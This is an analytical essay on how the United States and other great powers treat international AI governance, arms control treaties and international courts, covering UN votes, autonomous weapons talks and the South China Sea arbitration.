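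A conference of the parties reviews how they carry out the convention, but no court enforces it. Biden never sent it to the Senate, so it does not bind the United States.

### Human control of nuclear weapons

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss the risks of AI. On 16 November, Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments reported this in their accounts of the meeting, but the leaders did not sign a joint text.

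This was China's first public commitment of its kind with the United States, and it was easy for both leaders to make because neither wanted to hand the decision to a machine. It did not define human control or cover the warning systems used to detect an attack, so a leader could still make the final decision based on a faulty AI assessment. The two governments also did not agree on a way to verify the commitment.

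### Trump's rejection of global governance

In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told an AI summit in Paris that too much regulation could kill a transformative industry. The United States and Britain declined to sign the summit's non-binding declaration, which China and about sixty other countries and organisations supported. CSIS notes that American officials had not yet rejected global governance of AI outright.

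In August 2025, the United States did not block the UN General Assembly's consensus decision to create a scientific panel on AI and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. But on 24 September, the day before the dialogue's launch, Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI. No other country objected, and the United States stayed away from the launch, although Microsoft and Meta attended.

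The administration had set out its reasons in its AI Action Plan in July. The administration argued that international efforts often favoured "burdensome regulations" and cultural agendas at odds with American values, and that China's influence over those efforts was growing. It planned instead to spread American standards by exporting American chips, models and software. Kratsios also dismissed existential risk, the possibility that AI could destroy humanity, as an "ideological fixation".

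The concern about China has some basis. China's own action plan, published three days after the American one, named the UN as the main place for AI rules, and every government has an equal vote in the General Assembly. China also had an interest in rules that would weaken American export controls on advanced chips, and its vice foreign minister criticised those controls in the same Security Council debate. But the dialogue has no power to regulate anyone, and if the United States stays away, China has more room to shape it.

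The day before Kratsios spoke, Trump endorsed an international use of AI. He told the General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention with an AI verification system. The United States had rejected inspections under that treaty in 2001.

### The UN votes of 2025 and early 2026

The United States then voted against four UN measures on AI in less than three months.

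| Date | What the General Assembly approved | For | Against | Abstained | Other countries voting against |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 December 2025 | Completing draft elements of an agreement on autonomous weapons | 164 | 6 | 7 | Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia |
| 1 December 2025 | Informal talks on military AI | 167 | 5 | 5 | Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia |
| 1 December 2025 | Work toward keeping nuclear command systems under human control | 118 | 9 | 44 | Argentina, Britain, Burundi, Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia |
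| 12 February 2026 | The forty members of the scientific panel | 117 | 2 | 2 | Paraguay |

The figures for December come from the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). None of these resolutions could bind the United States.

The vote on military AI reversed the American position. The United States had voted for a similar resolution in 2024, Klare (2025) reports in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. According to the United Nations, the 2024 resolution asked the secretary-general for a report and encouraged voluntary help for developing countries. The new resolution added three days of talks in Geneva. American diplomats objected that it might lead to "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control" over the technology. Informal talks can lead to treaties, as they did with landmines,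 but the United States would still have been free to stay out of any treaty on military AI.

*156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025), by the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, expressed disappointment at how little the resolution asked for, calling it a "modest approach". The resolution encouraged governments to finish work they had already begun, with a view to negotiating later.

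The United States voted against the resolution on nuclear command systems, but this does not show that it wants machines to launch nuclear weapons. France and Britain also voted against it, although both had promised in 2022 to keep humans in control. According to the UN's press summary, the Assembly "demanded" human control, but the text of the resolution (UN General Assembly, 2025) is milder, stressing the urgent need for "common understandings" and confidence-building measures. The nuclear powers that opposed it may have disliked discussing their command systems with countries that have no nuclear weapons.

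### The scientific panel and the Global Dialogue

Lauren Lovelace, an American diplomat, told the General Assembly in February 2026 that the UN's 40-member scientific panel on AI was a "significant overreach". She also criticised how the UN had chosen the panel's members, and refused to "cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian governments might influence. Associated Press' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) reported that America's European and Asian allies voted for the panel, as did China and Russia. The members, selected from more than 2,600 candidates, included two Americans and two Chinese.

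Lovelace's objection was more convincing as a warning about future UN rules than as a description of the panel, whose job is to assess evidence. When the panel published its first report in July, its co-chairs declined to recommend policies because they thought recommendations would politicise the evidence.

On 20 February, at an AI summit in New Delhi, Kratsios repeated the administration's position in stronger terms. "We totally reject global governance of AI," he said, according to AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). He argued that a focus on speculative risks protected established companies from competition and kept developing countries from sharing in AI's benefits. He also warned that governments could use safety rules as tools of tyranny. The United States nevertheless endorsed the summit's non-binding declaration, as did China. Earlier that month, both countries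 had declined to sign a voluntary declaration on military AI at a conference in A Coruña, Spain.

The United States also sent a low-level representative to the first full session of the Global Dialogue, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, although the administration had publicly condemned the process. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that Katie Strickland, an adviser in Kratsios's office, spoke there about AI adoption, economic growth and uses of AI that preserve liberty.

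The session's main proposal was to connect existing AI initiatives and make their technical standards compatible. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) points out that this approach cannot impose binding limits on the United States or China. According to the panel's report, the United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has about 15 per cent, so an agreement without them would leave out most of that computing power.

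The United States and China have each built their own groups. The United States launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure supplies of chips, AI equipment and rare earths. By the end of June 2026, it had twenty-four signatories, including the EU. By then, thirty-four other countries had also joined the United States in a statement promoting AI growth. In July, twenty-nine countries signed an agreement to create China's World AI Cooperation Organization. Pax Silica's declaration is not binding, and the group suits the United States better than the UN does because Washington chooses whom to invite.

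### Dialogue with China

Trump told the General Assembly on 22 September 2026 that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. The next day the heads of two leading American AI companies asked the Security Council for international rules. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed starting with small agreements, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then building ways for governments to verify each other's promises. Sam Altman of OpenAI called for rapid sharing of information about incidents.

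On the morning of 24 September, the day he was due to meet Xi in Washington, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. Later that day, Xi said the two countries should keep AI under human control. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, found a gap between Trump's public position and his officials' diplomacy. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had already proposed that the two governments notify each other of AI incidents affecting national security.

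The White House announced in a fact sheet on 25 September that the United States and China had agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI. They would meet again by November and open a communication channel for incidents. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other. The fact sheet does not limit what either country may build or use.

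Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. The Chinese account again called for human control of AI, as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks contained this agreement.

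If Bessent's account is accurate and both governments take it literally, the commitment could restrict the United States more than the Pentagon's directive, which allows some weapons to attack without further human approval. But "involved" could mean approving each strike or merely deciding to switch a weapon on. Until the governments write down a definition, neither has a firm basis for accusing the other of a breach.

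### The talks on autonomous weapons

In the same week as the Shenzhen meeting, governments met in Geneva to decide whether to negotiate rules on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human intervention. They met under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 members decide by consensus, as they did when they failed to ban landmines in 1996.

In 2023, members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) told a group of experts to draft elements of an instrument on autonomous weapons "without prejudging its nature", which left open whether it would be legally binding. The Biden administration accepted that task but preferred non-binding rules. By September 2026, more than seventy countries considered the experts' work a sufficient basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements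 work at CCW GGE* (2026).

In a working paper on 4 November, the Trump administration proposed five more years of expert work toward a non-binding instrument on autonomous weapons (Edwards, 2026, *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*). It argued that governments could adopt and update non-binding rules faster as technology changed, whereas a treaty would create separate legal regimes because it would bind only the countries that ratified it. The administration also denied that anyone had shown autonomous weapons to be inherently indiscriminate, and argued that autonomous functions could reduce the danger to civilians.

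The argument about speed is reasonable because treaties are hard to amend and definitions of autonomy may soon be outdated. Precise weapons can also spare civilians. But many supporters of a treaty want to ban only some autonomous weapons, such as those that target people or that humans cannot adequately control, and regulate the rest. The objection to separate legal regimes applies to almost every treaty, including the chemical weapons and nuclear missile treaties that the United States joined.

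Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a binding protocol on autonomous weapons. About a hundred countries supported binding rules, according to *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. Russia blocked the conference's agenda on the first day. Like the United States, it argued that existing law already covers these weapons, but it also objected to opening any negotiations.

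The text weakened over the week. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the proposed "protocol" became an instrument with binding and non-binding parts, and then simply an instrument. At about two in the morning on 21 November, the draft still called for governments to "negotiate" prohibitions and restrictions. Russia rejected both the word "negotiate" and the reference to prohibitions. By half past three, the draft called only for governments to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

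The experts will do this work in 2027 and 2028. They will then recommend either a binding protocol or a non-binding framework, Jurist reports. The UN's disarmament chief called the outcome a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that others might view it less favorably, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The Red Cross regretted that governments had not agreed to negotiate a treaty.

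Løvold, whose newsletter is published by a group that campaigns for a treaty, concludes that both Russia and the United States got what they wanted. His account supports this better for Russia, which he says held out at the end. The United States had asked for five years and a non-binding result, but accepted two years and the possibility of a treaty. It gave up little because it can still veto a binding protocol in 2028. Supporters could negotiate a treaty elsewhere, as Canada and its partners did with landmines, but the United States could stay out of it.

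### The General Assembly in autumn 2026

In the autumn, 163 countries in the General Assembly's disarmament committee backed a new resolution on autonomous weapons, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. A year earlier, 156 countries in the committee had voted for action on these weapons.

Governments split much more evenly over civilian AI in late November, when the Assembly's economic committee approved a Russian draft on the UN's role in AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). The United States objected that the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches. The European Union complained that it was an attempt to influence a separate UN process before governments had discussed the substance. Canada, Australia and New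 Zealand objected mainly on procedural grounds.

Far more countries therefore voted with the United States than in February, when only Paraguay did. But its allies opposed this particular text, and most of them still support the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue, so their votes are poor evidence that they have adopted the American view of the UN.

### What changed between the administrations

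Neither the Biden administration nor the second Trump administration accepted a binding international rule on national security uses of AI. Biden's General Assembly resolution excluded military AI, his declaration on military AI was voluntary, and the convention he signed excluded defence. Both administrations preferred non-binding rules for autonomous weapons and dealt with China through leaders' statements and official talks, which the Senate does not have to approve and a later president can abandon.

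Limits on American military AI have come mainly from presidential policy. In October 2024, Biden's administration barred agencies from using AI to remove humans from decisions on nuclear weapons. In June 2026, Trump replaced Biden's memorandum on national security AI and told the Pentagon to update its directive on autonomous weapons within ninety days. Tanner and colleagues report that he also ordered agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their products. Presidents had changed landmine policy in the same way.

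The American attitude to voluntary multilateral rules changed the most. Biden's government wrote them, gathered signatures and tried to include China. Trump's government has usually treated them as a first step toward foreign control, although its signature in New Delhi shows that it will accept a sufficiently general text. It has also become more hostile to institutions that only study AI or provide a place to discuss it.

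Biden's policy was closer to exemptionalism than Trump's, because under him the United States promoted rules for AI while keeping its most sensitive uses outside them. The exemptions also covered other countries' security agencies, so this was a milder form of exemptionalism than demanding immunity for Americans alone. Trump has mostly refused to accept international AI rules. The United States still tries to restrict China's AI, but through export controls that it writes itself and can change without another country's consent.

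## How China and Russia treat courts and treaties

Other countries could learn little about the United States in particular from its resistance to outside judges if every great power behaved the same way. The natural comparison is with the other permanent members of the UN Security Council.

| | Britain | France | Russia | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice | Accepts, with exceptions | Ended in 1974 | Never accepted | Does not accept | Ended in 1986 |
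| International Criminal Court | Member | Member | Signed 2000, renounced 2016 | Never signed | Signed 2000, renounced 2002 |
| Law of the Sea Convention | Member | Member | Member | Member | Not a member |
| Landmine treaty | Member | Member | Not a member | Not a member | Not a member |
| Cluster munitions convention | Member | Member | Not a member | Not a member | Not a member |
| Covenant on Civil and Political Rights | Ratified | Ratified | Ratified | Signed 1998, not ratified | Ratified |

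Britain takes part in all six and France in five. Russia takes part in two, and China and the United States in one each. In formal membership, the United States looks more like its rivals than its allies. But the three do not always act together. In December 2025, Russia joined the United States in opposing UN resolutions on military AI, and China did not. Membership also shows only what a state has promised, and China and Russia have both disobeyed rulings under treaties they joined.

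### The South China Sea ruling

When China joined the Law of the Sea Convention in 1996, it agreed that another member could take it to arbitration without asking its permission again. Under the convention, a tribunal decides disputes about its own jurisdiction, a case goes ahead even if one side stays away, and the award is final and binding. Members may exclude a few kinds of dispute, and in 2006 China excluded those over sea boundaries, historic bays and titles, and military and law enforcement activities. Britain, France and Russia have made similar exclusions.

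The Philippines began a case against China in January 2013, months after Chinese ships took control of Scarborough Shoal, a ring of reefs and rocks west of Luzon. China claims rights over most of the South China Sea, inside a boundary on its maps known as the nine-dash line. The convention does not settle who owns islands, so the Philippines asked whether the line had any legal basis, how much sea a country could claim around each reef or rock, and whether China's conduct was lawful.

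China refused to take part but published its objections. It argued that the dispute was really about territory and sea boundaries, and that it and the Philippines had agreed to settle it by negotiation. The five arbitrators treated these objections as a formal challenge to their jurisdiction and rejected it. According to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *The Tribunal Renders Its Award* (2016), they held that deciding whether a state is entitled to a maritime zone is different from drawing a boundary where two zones overlap. They also found that a 2002 declaration between China and its neighbours was a political document that did not rule out arbitration.

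The arbitrators declined to judge a stand-off between Philippine marines and Chinese ships at Second Thomas Shoal because of the exclusion of military activities. But they did judge China's construction of artificial islands, because China had repeatedly said the work was not military.

On 12 July 2016, the tribunal ruled unanimously that China had no legal basis for claiming historic rights to resources inside the nine-dash line. It held that none of the Spratly Islands could generate a 200-mile economic zone, so certain waters belonged to the Philippines' zone alone. It found that China had violated Philippine rights there by obstructing fishing and oil exploration and by building an artificial island at Mischief Reef. It also found that China had acted unlawfully in keeping Filipino fishermen away from Scarborough Shoal, regardless of who owned the shoal.

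China called the award "null and void" in its Statement of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2016), issued the same day, and accused the Philippines of disguising a territorial dispute. The objection about boundaries was serious, because the arbitrators had to decide that no Chinese-claimed island generated an overlapping zone before they could assign any waters to the Philippines. That decision settled much of what a boundary negotiation would have covered. But China had agreed in 1996 that a tribunal would resolve this kind of disagreement. The United States was in the same position after it lost the argument over jurisdiction in the Nicaragua case.

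For the award's tenth anniversary, China's foreign ministry again complained that the case had violated the principle of state consent, according to the Asia Media Centre's *Manila marks a decade of the South China Sea ruling*. Hong (2026) describes the award as a frequently invoked but deeply contested point of reference in *South China Sea Arbitration at 10*. China's complaint is weakened by the fact that the convention does not require consent to each case.

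### What China did afterwards

China did not comply with most of the ruling, though it eased some of its restrictions for a time. Later in 2016, after the new Philippine president, Rodrigo Duterte, set the ruling aside to improve relations, Filipinos could fish around Scarborough Shoal again. Three years after the ruling, *Failing or Incomplete*, by the Asia Maritime Transparency Initiative, a Washington research project, found that China was complying with two of eleven parts of the ruling.

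Chinese control of the shoal has since tightened. Sato (2026), in *Occupational Risk?*, used ship-tracking data to measure coast guard patrols there in ship-days (one vessel present for one day). China's total was 516 ship-days in 2024, 1,099 in 2025 and 933 in the first half of 2026. Chinese and Philippine government vessels met on 112 days in those six months. China declared a nature reserve at the shoal in September 2025, and in May 2026 the Philippines found a floating Chinese platform in the lagoon. China called it a temporary research facility and removed it in June, and so far has not built anything permanent there. Wang (2026), in *Beijing and Manila trade blame over second day of Scarborough Shoal clashes*, reports that China's coast guard used water cannon during clashes at the shoal in July.

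China has also punished people who used the law against it. In 2019 two retired Philippine officials accused Chinese leaders before the International Criminal Court over conduct in the South China Sea. Hong Kong then refused both entry (Collinson 2026), including Albert del Rosario, a former foreign secretary closely involved in the arbitration. In July 2025 China banned Francis Tolentino, a former senator who had sponsored a law defining the Philippines' maritime zones. These bans are much milder than the American sanctions on the Court, but they serve a similar purpose.

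Like the United States, China has been more willing to obey rulings on trade. It ended its export quotas on rare earths in 2015 after losing a case at the World Trade Organization, although the metals have military uses.

### Russia and the *Arctic Sunrise*

In September 2013 Greenpeace activists tried to climb a Russian oil platform in the Arctic. The next day Russian officers boarded their ship, the *Arctic Sunrise*, and detained all thirty people aboard. The ship flew the Dutch flag, so the Netherlands brought a case under the Law of the Sea Convention. In November an international tribunal in Hamburg ordered Russia to release the ship and the people in return for a bond of €3.6 million.

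Russia refused to take part, citing its exclusion of disputes over law enforcement. A panel of arbitrators ruled in 2014 that the convention allows this exclusion only for disputes about fishing and marine research. In 2015 the panel held that Russia had needed Dutch consent to board the ship, and in 2017 it set damages at about €5.4 million.

Russia had by then freed the activists under an amnesty and returned the ship, but it presented both as its own decisions. In May 2019 it agreed to pay the Netherlands €2.7 million to settle the matter. This was half of what it owed and came more than five years after the seizure, but the United States paid Nicaragua nothing under the 1986 judgment.

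### Russia's break with other courts

Russia signed the Rome Statute in 2000 but never ratified it. In November 2016, two days after the Court's prosecutor had described the situation in Crimea as an armed conflict between Russia and Ukraine, Vladimir Putin ordered his government to renounce the signature. George W. Bush's administration had taken the same legal step in 2002. Neither renunciation removed the Court's jurisdiction over crimes on other countries' territory.

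After the Court issued a warrant for Putin in March 2023, Russia opened criminal cases against the Court's prosecutor and judges. In December 2025 a Moscow court convicted Karim Khan and eight judges in their absence and sentenced Khan to fifteen years in prison. Although the Russian measures threaten the Court's staff with prison, the American sanctions disrupt its work more, because staff can avoid Russia but need banks and software.

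Russia once accepted much closer supervision than the United States ever has. It joined the Council of Europe in 1996 and the European Convention on Human Rights in 1998, which let anyone in Russia take complaints to a court in Strasbourg whose judgments were binding. Russia usually paid the compensation the judges ordered but often let the underlying abuses continue. A law of December 2015 let Russia's Constitutional Court declare Strasbourg judgments unenforceable, and in 2017 the Constitutional Court blocked an award of about €1.9 billion to shareholders of the oil company Yukos.

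The Council of Europe expelled Russia on 16 March 2022, three weeks after the full invasion of Ukraine and a day after Russia announced it was leaving. The same day, the International Court of Justice ordered Russia to suspend its military operations, in a case Ukraine had brought under the Genocide Convention. Russia ignored the order. It stopped being a party to the European Convention on Human Rights six months later, when more than 17,000 complaints against it were still pending at the European Court of Human Rights.

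The United States accused Russia of secretly breaking the INF Treaty with a cruise missile called the 9M729. Russia denied it, said the missile's range was 480 kilometres, just under the treaty's limit, and made counter-accusations about American missile launchers in Romania. The United States never published its full evidence, but its NATO allies endorsed the charge in December 2018. In October 2025 Ukrainian officials said that Russia had fired 9M729s at Ukraine and that one had flown more than 1,200 kilometres. The treaty had ended by then, so the launches did not breach it, but a flight of that length would support the American accusation.

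### Do great powers ever accept an unwelcome ruling?

The day before the South China Sea award, the political scientist Graham Allison (2016) predicted in *Of Course China, Like All Great Powers, Will Ignore an International Legal Verdict* that China would ignore it. He claimed that no permanent member of the Security Council had ever accepted an international court's ruling that it believed infringed its sovereignty or national security. His examples were the Nicaragua and *Arctic Sunrise* cases and a 2015 ruling against a marine reserve that Britain had created around the Chagos Islands in the Indian Ocean. The National Interest's *Can China Really Ignore International Law?* objected that his argument made China's defiance look normal.

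French conduct over nuclear testing fits Allison's claim. Australia and New Zealand sued France at the International Court of Justice in 1973 over its atmospheric tests in the Pacific. France did not appear in court, continued testing despite a court order, and withdrew its acceptance of the court's compulsory jurisdiction in January 1974. The judges dropped the case that December because France had publicly promised to stop atmospheric tests. France continued testing underground until 1996.

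But British conduct contradicts the claim as Allison worded it. In 1996 the European Court of Human Rights barred Britain from deporting Karamjit Singh Chahal, a Sikh separatist, because he might face torture in India. The British government considered him a threat to national security and had detained him for six years. It released him the same day and later set up a commission to hear such cases. In 1999 the same court ruled against Britain's ban on homosexuals in the armed forces, which ministers had defended as necessary for military effectiveness. Britain lifted the ban within four months.

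Permanent members of the UN Security Council have also accepted rulings against them on territory. France and Britain asked the International Court of Justice to decide who owned the Minquiers and Ecrehos, two groups of islets in the English Channel. The court ruled for Britain in 1953, and France complied.

The Chagos dispute has become a more complicated example since Allison wrote. In 2019 the International Court of Justice advised that Britain should end its rule there as rapidly as possible. Britain at first rejected the opinion, which was not binding. In May 2025 it signed a treaty recognizing Mauritian sovereignty over the islands while keeping the British-American military base on Diego Garcia for at least ninety-nine years. The treaty still needed ratification, and Donald Trump, who had earlier supported it, attacked it in January 2026. Legal pressure evidently led Britain to agree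 to give up sovereignty over the islands, but not the base.

Britain has also let international prosecutors investigate its soldiers. The International Criminal Court's prosecutor spent years examining allegations that British troops had abused prisoners in Iraq, and found a reasonable basis to believe that they had committed war crimes. She closed the inquiry in December 2020 because she could not conclude that Britain was shielding the soldiers from justice, and Britain did not punish the Court. France was more cautious when it joined, using the Rome Statute's seven-year exemption from war crimes charges, which it gave up in 2008.

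Allison's claim is defensible in a narrower form. There is no clear case of a permanent member of the UN Security Council halting a military campaign because an international court ordered it to. The United States did not do so in Nicaragua, nor did Russia in Ukraine. But his broader claim treats the five members' quite different records as one. It is also hard to test, because whenever a government complies, a defender of the claim can say that its vital interests were not at stake.

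### Are all great powers exceptionalist?

Law professors Bradford and Posner, then at the University of Chicago, argue in *Universal Exceptionalism in International Law* (2011) that the United States is no more exceptional than any other powerful country. By exceptionalism they mean the view that one country's values should shape international law for everyone. They find a different version in each of three powers. The United States wants international law to promote free markets and liberal democracy, and to allow force against threats to them. The European Union wants it to advance human rights and social welfare through shared institutions. China puts sovereignty first and wants lighter duties for poorer countries.

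They define exemptionalism separately, as the claim that rules should bind every state but one, and deny that any of the three makes that claim. They argue that the American proposal for Security Council control over the International Criminal Court applied to every country on paper. They concede that the veto would have protected Americans in practice, but reply that the European design also protected Europeans, because European countries send few soldiers into combat and investigate their own crimes.

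This argument usefully corrects accounts that treat European preferences as neutral law, but it is weaker as a defence of American conduct. Bradford and Posner write that the United States never sought an exemption for Americans alone, but it asked more than a hundred governments to promise not to surrender Americans to the Court. They mention those agreements only in a footnote, which says they came after other countries had ratified. The security exclusion in the American agreement on nuclear inspections is another example of an American exemption.

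Robert Ahdieh, a law professor at Emory University, makes a broader objection in *A Response to Anu Bradford and Eric A. Posner by Robert Ahdieh* (2011). He suggests that critics of the United States may mean something else by exceptionalism. They may mean that the country gets its way, or escapes the rules, more often than others can. Ahdieh compares it to a driver who collects ten traffic tickets a month and is exceptional even though everyone speeds occasionally. Critics may also mean that the United States claims to act for the good of others. Or European views may by now have become the law, in which case the United States is breaking rules rather than proposing different ones.

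Posner (2011), in *A Response to Robert Ahdieh by Eric A. Posner*, replies that the European Union and China also claim to act selflessly, and that European interpretations cannot bind countries that never agreed to them. Both points are sound. On frequency, he argues that what matters is whether a powerful country helps or hurts others when it gets its way. This changes the subject from law to morality. A government deciding whether to rely on a treaty needs to know how often its partner breaks such treaties, and Bradford and Posner say they do not know how to measure that.

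### Staying out and disobeying

The United States has often openly refused to join courts and treaties, while China and Russia have more often joined and then disobeyed them. Bradford and Posner cite a similar contrast in human rights law, where authoritarian states often ratify treaties without reservations and then ignore them. The contrast is only partial. The United States also defied the Nicaragua judgment and tortured prisoners while it was a party to the Convention against Torture, and China has openly stayed out of the International Criminal Court.

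When a country openly refuses to be bound by a treaty, other countries can plan for it. The governments that met at Oslo in 1997 knew before they adopted the landmine treaty that the United States would not join. The Philippines, by contrast, spent three and a half years winning a case against China, which had agreed in advance to respect the ruling but then rejected it.

Yet when a treaty member disobeys a ruling, other states can still use that ruling. Fulcrum's *The 2016 South China Sea Arbitration Award Did Not Fail* argues that the award helped make the law of the sea the region's main framework for contesting maritime claims. Fulcrum's *Still Legally Relevant* finds that the award has subtly changed the practice of claimant states, even as clashes have become more frequent and more forceful. Indonesia, for example, cited the award in a 2020 note to the UN rejecting Chinese claims. In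 July 2020 the United States also endorsed the award, although no country could bring a similar case against the United States because it has not joined the convention.

Other governments can judge a state's future promises better by the obligations it has broken than by those it has refused to accept. A refusal shows which duties a state will not promise to carry out, but it does not reliably predict what the state will do. The United States, for example, went decades with almost no use of antipersonnel mines while outside the treaty banning them. A breach shows how a government behaves once keeping a promise has become a burden. Anyone negotiating missile limits with Russia now has reason to insist on inspections, and anyone with a territorial dispute with China has reason to doubt the value of an arbitration clause. Similarly, the Nicaragua case and the CIA's interrogation programme are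 better evidence of how far to trust American promises than the country's absence from the Law of the Sea Convention, most of which it observes.

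## Explanations of the pattern and the American debate over international law

Britain and France have joined most of the courts and treaties that the United States stays out of, so great-power status alone cannot explain the American record. Scholars have also pointed to the Senate, American conservatism, a distinctive idea of rights and the number of American soldiers abroad. Each explanation fits some cases well but fails badly on at least one.

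### Power

The simplest explanation is that the United States escapes international rules because nobody can stop it. Ignatieff calls this the realist account. It holds that countries such as France, Germany and Canada accept limits on themselves because the same limits might restrain stronger states, while the United States has had no stronger state to restrain. Robert Kagan, whose 2002 essay circulated widely in George W. Bush's administration, applied similar reasoning to history. Jorgensen (2019), in *Ideology in American International Law Policy*, summarizes Kagan's argument that Americans used the strategies of the weak when their country was weak, and that Europeans, who had once believed in military glory, turned to law after their power declined.

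If power were the main cause, exemptions should increase as American dominance grows, and to some extent they did. Between 1997 and 2002, when no rival came close to matching its power, the United States rejected the landmine treaty, the nuclear test ban and the biological weapons protocol, renounced its signature of the Rome Statute and left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Ruggie adds that Cold War presidents had tried to limit the embarrassment that exemptions caused abroad, especially over civil rights. After the Soviet Union collapsed, presidents had less reason to do so.

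But power determines only how much the United States can refuse, not which rules it will want to refuse. At the height of its power, it still accepted a good deal, including the Chemical Weapons Convention and three human rights treaties. The World Trade Organization (WTO) fits the explanation based on power worst. The political scientist Andrew Moravcsik argues in *Why Is U.S. Human Rights Policy So Unilateralist?* that powerful countries should be especially wary of courts, because their power helps them in a negotiation but not in front of a judge. Yet in 1994, with no superpower rival left, Congress accepted WTO judges whose rulings the United States could not veto. The theory also fits the present poorly. China is a far stronger rival than it was in 2000, but Donald Trump's second administration has gone further against international courts than any government before it.

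### The Senate and the states

Another explanation is constitutional. Moravcsik points out that nearly all other rich democracies ratify treaties by a simple majority of one chamber or by a government decision. The American two-thirds rule lets a minority of senators block a treaty, and the Senate overrepresents rural, southern and western states relative to their populations. Federalism is another obstacle because the states control much of criminal justice.

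This account predicts that treaties will fail even when the president and most senators want them. The League of Nations had majority support in the Senate in 1919 and 1920, as the disabilities convention did in 2012. Federalism and the lack of a statute allowed Texas to execute José Medellín against the president's wishes. The two-thirds rule can also influence presidents before any vote. Bolton argued in *Should We Take Global Governance Seriously?* (April 2000) that Bill Clinton had held back from the landmine treaty and the Rome Statute partly to avoid embarrassing defeats in the Senate.

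The hardest cases for this explanation are the American departures from the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice (ICJ). The Senate had consented to compulsory jurisdiction and to the protocols on consular and diplomatic disputes, but Ronald Reagan, George W. Bush and Trump ended those commitments without asking it. The two-thirds rule has also stayed the same since 1789, so it cannot explain why the Senate approved several human rights treaties around 1990 and then almost stopped. Jorgensen makes the related objection that although divided institutions help decide whose beliefs prevail, somebody must first hold those beliefs.

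### A conservative minority with a veto

Moravcsik argues that the United States resists human rights treaties because it is powerful, stably democratic, unusually conservative and politically decentralized, and that no other country has all four traits.

Moravcsik's least obvious explanation is that the United States is a stable democracy. A government gains little by letting an outside court overrule it, unless it fears that its domestic enemies will destroy democracy. New democracies in postwar Europe had that fear and wanted a human rights court to protect their institutions. Britain, the Netherlands, Sweden, Denmark, Norway and Luxembourg felt safer and at first sided with Greece, Turkey, Spain and Portugal against compulsory enforcement. The United States had even less to gain. But the stable European democracies later accepted the court, so Moravcsik needs his other causes to explain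 why the United States did not follow.

Moravcsik explains the pattern by domestic politics. Human rights treaties tend to support positions that American liberals already hold on race, labour, welfare and the family, so Americans divide over them by party. When Human Rights Watch and the American Civil Liberties Union listed American human rights violations in 1993, almost every item was a Democratic cause. Opponents of the treaties also care more than supporters do. Senate staff told Moravcsik they received a hundred letters against the Convention on the Rights of the Child for every letter in favour.

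The theory predicts that human rights treaties will pass only when Democrats are strong. Moravcsik reports that, up to 2000, the Senate had never approved a binding one when Democrats held fewer than 55 seats. But in the most famous case, the Senate approved the Genocide Convention in February 1986, when Republicans held 53 seats and Democrats 47. Moravcsik lists it under a Senate with 55 Democrats, but Democrats reached 55 seats only after the elections that November. The Senate also approved the two protocols on children's rights in 2002, when Democrats had about fifty seats.

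The Genocide Convention is the worst fit for the 55-seat rule because a Republican Senate approved it. It is less of a problem for the broader theory, since the Senate attached conditions that dealt with conservatives' main fears. The theory explains less outside human rights. A Senate with a Democratic majority passed the American Service-Members' Protection Act in 2002, so hostility to the International Criminal Court was not confined to a conservative minority.

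### Culture and rights

Many writers trace the pattern to what Americans believe about their country. Ignatieff argues that presidents since 1945 have promoted human rights abroad with missionary conviction, as "American values writ large". People who think they are spreading their own Bill of Rights see little reason to adopt other countries' versions. Paul Kahn, a contributor to Ignatieff's book, adds that Americans regard rights as legitimate when they have made them through their own institutions. Ignatieff's example is the death penalty, which European politicians abolished although most polls showed that their voters wanted to keep it. American voters have had more influence over whether to keep it.

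If culture is the cause, the United States should refuse rules that conflict with its own tradition and accept rules that match it. Its reservations on hate speech and juvenile executions fit this well, as does American distrust of the UN. The American Interest's *The Paradox of International Action* (2006) observes that Americans complain about the UN's lack of democratic legitimacy much more than Europeans do. It mentions that Libya, then a dictatorship, chaired the UN Human Rights Commission in 2003.

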